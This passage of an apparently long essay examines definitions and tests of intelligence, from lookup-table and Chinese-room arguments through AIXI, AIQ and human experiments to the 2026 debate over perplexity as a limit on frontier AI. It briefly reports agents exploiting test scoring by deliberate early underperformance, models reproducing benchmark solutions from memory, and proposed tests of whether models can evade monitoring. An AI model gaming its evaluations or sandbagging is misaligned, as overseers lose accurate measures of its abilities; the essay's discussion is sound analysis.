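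*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (Shieber, 2015) reports a calculation, based only on the physical limits on storing and moving information, showing that no memorising machine could pass a Turing test lasting more than a few seconds. A long, successful conversation is therefore good evidence that a machine is not just looking up its answers.

Block replies that his machine only needs to be logically possible, since the definition was supposed to state what intelligence is. This is a good answer to anyone who offers the definition as an analysis of the ordinary concept. It is less effective against Legg and Hutter if they are offering an explication in Carnap's sense, which may depart from ordinary usage if it is fruitful. A definition that misclassifies a machine nobody can build may still be useful to science. Block anticipated this answer too, and objected that nobody had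 given any reason to expect such a definition to be fruitful in psychology. That objection doesn't so much refute an explication as show that its usefulness still has to be demonstrated.

### Is the table really unintelligent?

McDermott also disputes step 5. If psychologists wrote a program that accurately modeled someone's mind, another program could automatically replace more and more of the model's calculations with stored results, until only a table remained. Programmers often speed up software by storing results, and nobody thinks a chess program becomes stupid when it stores the results of a few calculations. McDermott concludes that anyone who attributes mental states to the original model should also attribute them to the table.

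That doesn't quite follow. Many small changes can together remove a property even though no single one does, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. Block could also say that any thinking took place while the second program was filling in the table. But McDermott shows that the intuition about the toaster is less secure than it seems. People picture a trivial search through a list and forget that the list would contain the results of an enormous amount of intelligent work.

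*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, accepts that his machine isn't intelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If this is right, a behavioural definition needs a better description of intelligent behaviour, and Block's example gives no reason to examine inner processes.

### Does it matter how an agent succeeds?

Look-up tables are a serious problem for the universal intelligence score. The total reward in each environment is limited, so an agent earns nearly all of it within some finite time. A finite table that stored AIXI's actions over a long enough period could therefore score as close as you like to AIXI's maximum. Such a table would outscore any ordinary learning program, although nobody could build it or work out what to put in it.

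Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional". They admit that Block's machine is "worrisome", but reply that they "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. The important point for them is that an agent with a very high score can solve a huge range of problems.

Critics can fairly answer that this changes the subject from intelligence to capability. When people call a student intelligent, they usually mean more than that the student gets the right answers. They would take it back if they learned that the student had memorised the answers from a stolen exam. Capability is still the right thing to measure for some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a machine can run a power station, or take one over, may not need to know how it does so.

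An agent's method matters when testers try to find out how capable it is, because they see only a small sample of its behaviour and have to guess the rest. If they knew its reward in every environment, its method would tell them nothing more about its success. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, describe a case involving SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI models fix faults in published software. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on it, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. A memorised solution gets the same mark as one the model has worked out, but only the second suggests that the model could fix a new fault. Legg and Hutter can accept this without changing their definition of intelligence. They would say that an agent's method is evidence about its intelligence, while Block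 would say that it is part of what makes the agent intelligent.

### The Chinese room

In a related argument published in 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but has a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker could have written. The person doesn't understand a word, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A common objection is that the person is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rule book, apply it mentally and still not understand Chinese.

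Searle's conclusion is much broader than Block's. Searle concludes that no program, however sophisticated, understands anything merely by running. Block objects to one extremely simple way of producing replies, and believes that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent.

Legg and Hutter answer Searle much as they answer Block. If understanding improves an agent's performance in any well-defined situation, their score already reflects it. If it makes no measurable difference anywhere, they say it is of no practical concern and they are not sure how to define it. This reply defends the score as a measure of performance, but it doesn't answer Searle's question. He stipulated that the room performs as well as someone who understands, so no measure of performance could show whether the room understands.

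### A definition without an explanation

In online forums, AIXI's defenders often define intelligence as the degree to which an agent approximates AIXI. When someone complains that nobody has defined the word, or that every definition depends on comparison with humans, the defenders reply that Hutter has solved both problems.

Some critics answer that "intelligence" is only a name for something nobody can yet explain. They compare it with iron ore, which people before modern chemistry could define as rock of a certain appearance that yields iron when smelted. That definition was useful to miners, but it didn't explain why that rock yields iron and other rocks don't. Other critics argue that intelligence is supposed to be useful, so any reasoning that leads to a maximally intelligent but useless agent must contain a mistake.

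Chess helps to test these claims because perfect chess has an exact definition. A perfect player always makes a move that leads to the best result it can force. In most positions nobody can identify such a move with certainty, because there are too many continuations to follow to the end. The definition still gives "mistake" a precise meaning, and people used it to build the table of perfect play for endings with seven or fewer pieces. But neither the definition nor the table explains how Garry Kasparov found good moves.

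The objection that AIXI is useless confuses the agent with its formula. If the agent existed, it would be extremely useful. The formula is of little use to an engineer, but that doesn't make it a bad definition, just as the definition of a perfect chess player isn't wrong because nobody can build one.

The critics are more convincing when they say that the definition doesn't make AI easier to build. When computer scientists show that solving a new problem would also solve a known, very hard one, they conclude that the new problem is hard too. Similarly, if a good enough approximation to AIXI would be an AGI, then finding that approximation is at least as hard as building an AGI.

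The defenders' slogan about approximating AIXI is also ambiguous. If "approximating" means getting a similar score, a giant lookup table approximates AIXI very well, and the slogan doesn't explain how agents are intelligent. If it means working in a similar way, there is little reason to think that people approximate AIXI at all.

The theory behind AIXI does offer some explanation. Solomonoff's proof shows that his predictor succeeds because it gives the true process some weight from the start, and so can learn from its errors. This also applies to learners that consider far fewer hypotheses, so it helps explain why one kind of system works and another doesn't. It doesn't explain how a system with limited time and memory could find good hypotheses in the first place.

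### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith doubt that anyone will find the missing explanation in a form that a computer could use. In a book first published in 2022 and again in their October 2026 paper, they argue that AGI is impossible. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. According to Landgrebe and Smith, such systems keep evolving, depend on context and never settle into equilibrium, so mathematics can model them only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce what such a system does.

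They express the main difficulty in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic, for a given quantity, if the average over one long run equals the average across many separate runs. One of their examples, from the physicist Ole Peters, is a non-ergodic gamble that multiplies your wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5% per round, but a typical player loses about 5% per round, because one win and one loss turn $100 into $90. If everyone starts with $100, the average wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while a typical player has about 50 cents.

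Machine learning normally relies on training data that resemble the situations a system will meet later. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the future will not resemble the data, and good results in training do not guarantee good results afterwards.

This is a real problem for machine learning, but it doesn't show that machine intelligence is impossible. The gamble isn't ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that it is much simpler than a real complex system, but it still shows that non-ergodicity alone doesn't put a system beyond mathematics. Solomonoff's error bound also holds for any computable process, ergodic or not. A child's experience is a limited sample of a changing world too, yet the child grows up able to deal with new situations. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic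 processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They don't identify what allows a brain to do this and prevents a machine from doing it.

One reply to Landgrebe and Smith draws on the physicist David Deutsch, who proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. They answer that this principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the initial state of the brain's roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles. They add that a simulation of one brain still couldn't predict an open environment. Their point about measurement is a convincing objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but their point about prediction is weak, since the original brain can't reliably predict an open environment either.

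### Modelling a brain and defining a capacity

William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, says that "cannot" can mean either that something is provably impossible or that nobody can do it now. Turing proved by contradiction that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof. Rapaport points out that they repeatedly refer to "existing" or "known" mathematics, which at most supports the claim that nobody can model complex systems now. In their book they quote eminent physicists who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics impossible, but people before Newton could hardly have imagined calculus. Their 2026 paper makes Rapaport's reading more plausible, because in it they say that the behaviour of a complex system may be computable once someone knows the right model, and that the obstacle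 is obtaining the model.

Rapaport's more important objection is that AGI doesn't require a perfect model of the brain. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." One system can produce the same results as another without using the same steps, as when two programs sort the same list by different methods. In Marr's terms, Landgrebe and Smith demand a copy at the implementation level, whereas an AI researcher may need to match only what people can do.

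He also denies that a machine must be perfect to count as generally intelligent. People drive cars, hold conversations and respond to emergencies with incomplete models of the world, and they make mistakes. A useful model has to leave things out, because anyone who attended to everything would be unable to act. If incomplete models are good enough for people, Landgrebe and Smith need to show why they couldn't be good enough for a machine.

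Landgrebe and Smith's argument therefore has little bearing on Legg and Hutter's definition, which doesn't mention brains. You could accept their whole argument and still use the universal intelligence score to state their conclusion that no machine will ever do as well as a person in environments like ours. Similarly, a definition of flight doesn't need a theory of birds, and a proof that nobody can model a bird exactly wouldn't show that aeroplanes are impossible.

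Recent events contradict one of Landgrebe and Smith's predictions, that tests with new, unpublished material will show that machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training data. Seventeen days after the date on their paper, OpenAI released an AI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems. In *The Exponential Time Refutation*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reported that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026) published a separate refutation in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and one of its models had found the core algorithm with no human input. The training data could not have contained these proofs, because nobody had found them before.

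Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and is not a complex system in their sense, so success there doesn't show that a machine can manage a long friendship or a political crisis. This reasonably defends their narrower claim about open-ended situations. But finding those proofs required much of what people ordinarily call intelligence, and the machines found them without anyone first building a mathematical model of a mathematician's brain.

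## What happens when the definition is turned into a test?

Legg and Hutter could rank simple programs by reasoning about them, but they did not know whether a person would outscore the learning programs of their day. The obvious way to find out is to give people and programs the same test. The definition cannot serve as that test because it contains an incomputable quantity and infinitely many environments, so test designers have to choose a finite sample of tasks, a workable measure of simplicity and a time limit.

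Ordinary IQ tests would not suit machines, because an IQ score describes a person's standing in a group, with the average set at 100. Legg and Hutter pointed out that some machines could be many orders of magnitude better than others, and that every advance in technology would change the group. A machine's score could fall from 120 to 90 in a year without the machine getting any worse. They therefore wanted an absolute scale.

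### Letter series with a calculated difficulty

In 1998 the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague published the C-test, which has such a scale. The test-taker has to give the next letter in a series. An easy item is a, d, g, j, where each letter comes three places after the one before, so the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. It alternates between a series that goes back one letter at a time (a, z, y, x) and one that goes forward two (a, c, e), so the answer is g.

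IQ testers measure an item's difficulty by counting how many people get it wrong. The C-test instead bases difficulty on the length of the shortest program that generates the series on a small imaginary computer. Calculating this length takes a lot of computation. Legg and Joel Veness (2011) report in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that working out the complexity of a 15-symbol program required running more than 2 trillion programs.

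People who took the C-test found the more complex series harder, and those who did well tended to do well on a conventional IQ test too. This is encouraging, because the difficulty ratings did not depend on anyone's performance. But the designers chose a computer that steps through the alphabet in order, as people do. On a computer that steps through letters in keyboard order, q, w, e, r would have a shorter program than a, b, c, d, and the ratings would probably fit people less well.

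### Do people prefer simple patterns?

Legg and Hutter found some support for Occam's razor in Raven's progressive matrices, a widely used test of abstract reasoning. A test-taker might see a circle in a box, then a circle with a cross in it, then a circle with a triangle in it, and have to choose the next figure. The correct answer continues the simplest pattern that fits. High scorers must therefore be good at judging which pattern is simplest, at least by the standards of the people who wrote the test.

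Experiments on how people learn categories give more direct evidence. In 2000 the psychologist Jacob Feldman reported that a category defined by yes-or-no features is harder to learn the longer its shortest logical formula is. Suppose objects are either black or white, and either round or square. "Black" mentions one feature and "black and round" mentions two. "Black or round, but not both" takes four mentions when written using only "and", "or" and "not", as "black and not round, or round and not black". People find this last kind of category much harder to learn than one that depends on a single feature. Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi have reviewed evidence that a preference for simplicity drives many mental processes, including perception and learning.

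Such findings make it more plausible that a measure based on simplicity is related to human intelligence. They do not support any particular way of measuring simplicity, because the length of a formula depends on the vocabulary. If the language had a single word for "one or the other but not both", the formula for the hardest of the three categories would be as short as "black and round". Experiments like Feldman's can help identify the language in which people find things simple, but that language is specific to humans, and Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not depend on any one species.

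### Tests in which actions have consequences

Legg and Veness consider the C-test incomplete because it is passive. The next letter in a series is the same whatever you answer, so you never need to explore, whereas an agent in Legg and Hutter's sense affects what happens next.

In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive test that could in principle assess animals, robots and extraterrestrials as well as people. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any time, and the estimate improves the longer the test runs. It starts with simple, brief environments and moves on to harder ones as the subject succeeds. A test with one fixed difficulty and speed could not usefully compare subjects as different as a tortoise and a program that acts a million times a second.

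*Measuring Intelligence through Games* sketches another anytime test, which samples games instead of environments in general, and explains how agents could exploit careless scoring. If the score is reward divided by the time used, a "hyperactive" agent can score well by acting randomly at enormous speed. If the score is improvement between early and late attempts, an agent can play badly on purpose at first. The paper proposes dividing each trial into two phases. Rewards count only in the second phase, and the agent decides when to leave the first, learning phase, but can't return to it. The environment then restarts, and the score is the average reward per completed game, or zero if the agent never switches.

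This rule changes what the test measures. In the 2007 definition, every reward counts from the first cycle, so exploring can lower an agent's score. With a separate learning phase, an agent can make any number of instructive mistakes without losing points, provided it leaves enough time to be assessed. The paper also reintroduces human preferences by recommending games partly because they are of obvious interest to gamers.

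### Legg and Veness's random worlds

Legg and Veness made the most direct attempt to turn the definition into a working test, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoided calculating complexity altogether. Instead of weighting each environment, they generated programs at random, much as in Solomonoff's coin-tossing method, so an ordinary average already gives short programs more influence:

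$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

Here $p_1$ to $p_N$ are the sampled programs, and $\hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the total reward that the agent earns in one trial with program $p_i$.

The earlier example had three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. In 1,024 random draws, their shortest programs would come up about 128 times, 32 times and once. If every other draw gave no reward, the generalist that earns 0.6 in all three would average about 0.094, which matches its exact score. The specialist that succeeds only in the 10-bit environment is harder to assess, because there is a 37% chance that this environment never comes up and the specialist scores 0.

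The programs were in BF, a language with eight one-character instructions, such as "move right", "add one" and "write output". Legg and Veness chose it because random programs in it are easy to generate, and added an instruction that produces a random symbol. Each cycle of a trial went as follows:

1. The test wrote the agent's recent actions on the program's input tape.
2. The program ran for up to 1,000 steps.
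3. The first symbol it wrote, rescaled to between −100 and 100, became the reward, and the next became the observation.
4. The agent chose another action.

About 90% of programs finished within the time limit. Legg and Veness discarded the others, whether they were slow or would never have stopped. They also dropped the rule that an environment's total reward can never exceed 1, since nobody can check whether an arbitrary program obeys it. Instead, they fixed the length of each trial and the range of rewards in each cycle.

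An extra bit at the start of each program determined whether its rewards changed sign. Legg and Veness ran each program both ways, so an agent acting at random would score zero on average. If an environment gives the same rewards whatever the agent does, its two versions cancel out and add nothing to any agent's score.

They tested six agents. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the order from lowest to highest was:

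| Agent | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Random | picks any action |
| Freq | usually repeats the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation |
| Q(λ) | does the same, but also gives credit to earlier actions that led to a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | does the same as Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | builds a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures |

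MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, lost its lead in shorter trials, apparently because its complex model takes a long time to learn. The other agents stayed in the same order. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per decision consistently raised its score. Letting it use more of its recent history seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point, though Legg and Veness thought longer trials might change this.

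The test ranked the algorithms in the order most researchers would have expected, which is both the main evidence for it and its main weakness. Legg and Veness acknowledged that no experiment can confirm that an intelligence test is correct. Their experiment showed that the definition can produce sensible results in practice, but only in the sense that the results matched existing opinions about which algorithms are cleverer.

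AIQ also provides some evidence about the choice of programming language. The results were much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or swapped the positions of the reward and the observation, but these are small changes to one language. They expected that a machine resembling Lisp would favour agents that are good with lists, and that one resembling Prolog would favour agents that are good with logical rules. They took some comfort from BF being the first and only machine they tried, since they would have had to be unlucky to pick a strange one. This is reasonable evidence that strange results are not inevitable, but only tests in very different languages could show how much the ranking depends on the language.

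No person took the AIQ test, and a human volunteer would probably find much of it dull or baffling. Nearly 40% of the valid programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found that programs with fewer than five did not produce very interesting environments. At 30 symbols, many environments looked "quite incomprehensible" to them.

### People against a table of numbers

In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues did put people and a program in the same environments. The program used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation. After every step it makes a small correction:

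$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward and $s'$ the situation that follows. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. Suppose the table rates an action at 4. Taking it brings a reward of 1 and leads to a situation whose best action is rated 5. If future rewards count in full, the new evidence supports a rating of 1 + 5 = 6, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the program raises its estimate from 4 to 4.2. The program has no other information, including about what the situations represent.

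The environments had 3, 6 or 9 states, with random connections between them. Reward and punishment moved among the states along a fixed, randomly chosen path. The researchers measured each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a common file-compression program. Legg and Veness report that the people did no better than the Q-learning program.

The test may miss most of what makes people intelligent. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments consisted of simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. With at most nine states, the program needed only a small table, which it remembered perfectly, while a person had to keep arbitrary connections in their head. People also had little chance to use language, knowledge of physical objects or an understanding of other people. Once a table has captured the useful patterns in such a small environment,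 a better mind may have nothing left to find, just as a test of single-digit addition cannot distinguish a mathematician from a schoolchild.

Legg and Hutter had also pointed out that in reward-based tests generally, an animal or machine given only rewards has to discover what the task is as well as learn how to do it, and its score doesn't separate the two. A person who spends the first twenty moves wondering what the experimenter wants may score lower than a program that simply responds to the rewards.

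The other possible conclusion is that people are less general than they think. On this view, people's advantage depends on familiar features of human life, and they lost it when the experiment removed those features. Defenders of universal intelligence cannot easily dismiss the experiment as unfair, because their definition deliberately ignores what is familiar to humans and gives simple environments most of the weight.

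The experiment is too narrow to establish either conclusion about intelligence as a whole. Its environments were not a sample of all computable ones, and Legg and Veness objected that the design departed significantly from the definition. The experiment supports the first conclusion better, because its small environments gave people few chances to use their strengths. But it shows that an agent can score well on an abstract reward test without anything like a human mind. Anyone who expects people to win such tests needs to explain which environments they would win in, and why those environments should count for so much.

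### Prediction, compression and perplexity

Researchers now rarely give large language models tests like AIQ. They more often measure how well a model predicts text, which has its own connection to Solomonoff's theory.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability $p$, its log-loss for that token is $-\ln p$. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, while a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Perplexity converts the average loss over $n$ tokens into a number that is easier to interpret:

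$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Any model that predicts text can also compress it. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains this with a theorem Claude Shannon published in 1948. The best possible code uses on average $-\log_2 p$ bits for something with probability $p$, so likely tokens get short codes. A model that gives each token of a 1,000-token text a probability of 1/4 can store the text in about 2,000 bits, while one that gives each token 1/2 needs about 1,000. The paper found that language models' average benchmark scores rise almost linearly as the models compress text better. "Intelligence" in the title means those benchmark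 scores, so the result shows that two ways of ranking models agree but doesn't show that compression is intelligence.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, which is the limit of how far the text can be compressed. It is a stricter measure than perplexity because the program has to contain everything needed to reproduce the text. Perplexity doesn't count the size of the language model, although a recipient needs a copy of the same model to read a text compressed with it.

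Perplexity is also an average, so one important error may barely change it. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.99 to every token of a 1,000-token answer except the one that matters, to which it gives 0.01. Its perplexity is 1.015, compared with 1.010 if it had given that token 0.99 too. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proves a related result. If a compact model of the usual type predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it predicts wrongly with very low perplexity.

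### Does training on text approximate Solomonoff induction?

Solomonoff's predictor is also an excellent compressor. It gives any sequence at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times its true probability, and halving a probability adds one bit to the code. Its code is therefore at most $K(\mu)$ bits longer than one based on knowing the true process $\mu$ in advance. For a process with a complexity of 100 bits, that is at most 100 extra bits, even over a billion tokens.

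Training can push an ordinary network in the same direction. Suppose its data come from many sources, and the network isn't told which source produced a given passage. The lowest possible average log-loss comes from giving each source a starting weight equal to its share of the data and updating the weights as the passage continues, the same calculation as in the example of the two-headed coin. A network that gets close to this loss must therefore make nearly the same predictions, even though nobody programmed it to use Bayes' rule. If the sources are randomly generated programs, those predictions approach Solomonoff's. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of such programs and reported that networks can learn widely applicable methods of prediction from this kind of data.

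Commercial language models learn mainly from human writing and code, so their starting weights reflect what people write about. One could call the result an approximation to Solomonoff induction on a reference machine that favours human concerns, which is close to Genewein and colleagues' suggestion to train on interesting sources. The argument also describes the best possible network, whereas real networks have limited size and training. Experiments are needed to find out how close they come to the ideal.

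AIXI has to choose actions as well as predict, so even a perfect predictor would be only half of it. Under Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, AIXI predicts its own experience well but still acts foolishly forever. Low perplexity could therefore show, at best, that a model can do the predictive part.

### OpenAI's yardstick

The question became practical in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a "shared benchmark for general intelligence". In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI systems.

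overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures, which are logarithms of perplexity, like $L$ above. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the next window begins at about 2.0.

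On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They suggested perplexity as the measure, but no point on Pachocki's scale represents a human being. Testing people on the same text would add one, but the result would be misleading. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, which were far less capable than people at most other things. As in the Q-learning experiment, people do badly on a task that suits machines. By this measure AI surpassed people years ago, and the size of its lead doesn't indicate how much harder it would be to control.

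Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the scale has remained useful as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A model can get full marks in an exam, but there is nearly always some text that it could predict better. However, text contains some uncertainty that no predictor can remove, and nobody knows how much. Pachocki listed this unknown floor among the problems with the proposal. Without knowing the floor, it is hard to judge whether a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 is a small step or most of the remaining possible improvement.

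The number also doesn't show what a model will be able to do. Pachocki does not know which abilities to expect in the next window. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values.

### Why the same text can give different scores

Two companies cannot compare their figures directly, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides the page into 1,000 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.90. If the other divides it into 1,300, its average is 0.69, which would put it inside Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim (2026) raised this objection in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's models use many more tokens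 per word than OpenAI's, so a direct comparison would make them look much closer to any limit.

*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by multiplying each model's average loss by its own number of tokens to recover the total, then expressing the totals in a common unit. In the example both totals are 900, so the difference disappears. The models also have to read the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could fairly easily assemble a shared set of texts. This problem therefore looks like the easiest to solve.

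### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss "an excellent research tool" but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that Pachocki's measure applies only to pretraining, the first stage of development, when a model learns to predict text. The measure does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, when the model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

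*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. The figures compare the pretraining loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
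| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting text, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 and is less capable. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern, since three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates its minimum capability, not its maximum.

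Other evidence suggests that perplexity misses much of the progress in models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, later ones scored higher on the same index, by about 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by about 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of their progress would have continued if perplexity had not changed. The plausible range for that share is wide, from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov says the figure may not apply to the leading companies' private models.

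The balance also shifts over time. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became much more capable. It then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact, partly because the loss is measured on code, which recent models are trained on more. Ivanov's results were about the same for code and web pages, which makes this explanation less likely.

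These figures count strongly against using perplexity alone as a measure of general intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense, which is defined by success. They do not refute the theory connecting prediction with intelligence, since prediction is only half of AIXI. Reinforcement learning trains a model to choose outputs that achieve something, so it is not surprising that it can greatly improve performance without improving text prediction.

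### What happens when the measure becomes a limit

Kaplan's other objections are about how companies could respond to a limit by making their loss look worse without making their models weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but it would be harder to judge a company that changed its training objective for a possibly legitimate reason. Perplexity has been informative partly because companies had good reason to lower it, and a limit would encourage them to keep it high.

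A limit on pretraining might also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still support a limit on perplexity as one part of a larger system, because they expect it to slow progress and think the rules could improve over time.

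Kaplan would add three measurements: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score would reflect the improvement from GPT-4o to o3, which perplexity does not capture. But the score is an average over benchmarks, so it depends on which ones people select and how they combine them. Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid those choices by weighting every computable environment by its simplicity.

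## How well does psychology understand human intelligence?

An IQ score has the same weakness as an average over AI benchmarks, because both depend on which tasks someone chose. Alfred Binet, who published the first modern intelligence test in 1905, picked 30 short tasks, such as counting coins, comparing weights and remembering digits. He wanted to identify children with learning problems, which didn't require a theory of intelligence.

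A year earlier, Charles Spearman had reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different, such as vocabulary and rotating shapes in the mind. This pattern, called the positive manifold, makes the choice of tasks matter less than one might expect. Hundreds of studies have found it, and Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call it "perhaps the most replicated result in all of psychology". Psychologists still disagree about what causes it.

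### How stable are the scores, and what do they predict?

Psychologists measure the stability of scores with correlations. A correlation of 1 between two sets of scores means that everyone keeps the same relative position, and a correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 205 studies that had tested the same people more than once, with a total of 87,408 participants. For people tested at 20 and again five years later, the average correlation was 0.76. Someone who scored 130 the first time would therefore score about 123 the second time, on average, and roughly two thirds of such people would score within 10 points of that.

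Differences between people's intelligence test scores partly persist throughout life. Researchers in Scotland retested people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11, and found a correlation between the two scores of 0.67 after 59 years and 0.54 after 79 years. Young children's scores are much less stable. Breit and colleagues take a correlation of 0.80 as the minimum for decisions about an individual, and they expect children's scores to reach it only after age seven and only over short intervals.

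The scores also predict things outside the test. *Intelligence and school grades* (2015) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, and covers 240 independent samples. *The Predictive Validity of Four Intelligence Tests for School Grades* gives its main results, which appear in the table below. The correlations with standardised school tests come from *Does Students' Level of Intelligence Moderate the Relationship Between Socio-Economic Status and Academic Achievement?*, those with job performance from *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), and those with creative achievement from Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*

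| Outcome | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised school tests | 0.61 to 0.77 | |
| School grades | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Job performance, studies since 2000 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Creative achievement | 0.16 | |

The high correlation with school tests is not very surprising, since Binet designed his test with schools in mind and both kinds of test consist of short problems solved on paper. Grades also depend on self-control and motivation.

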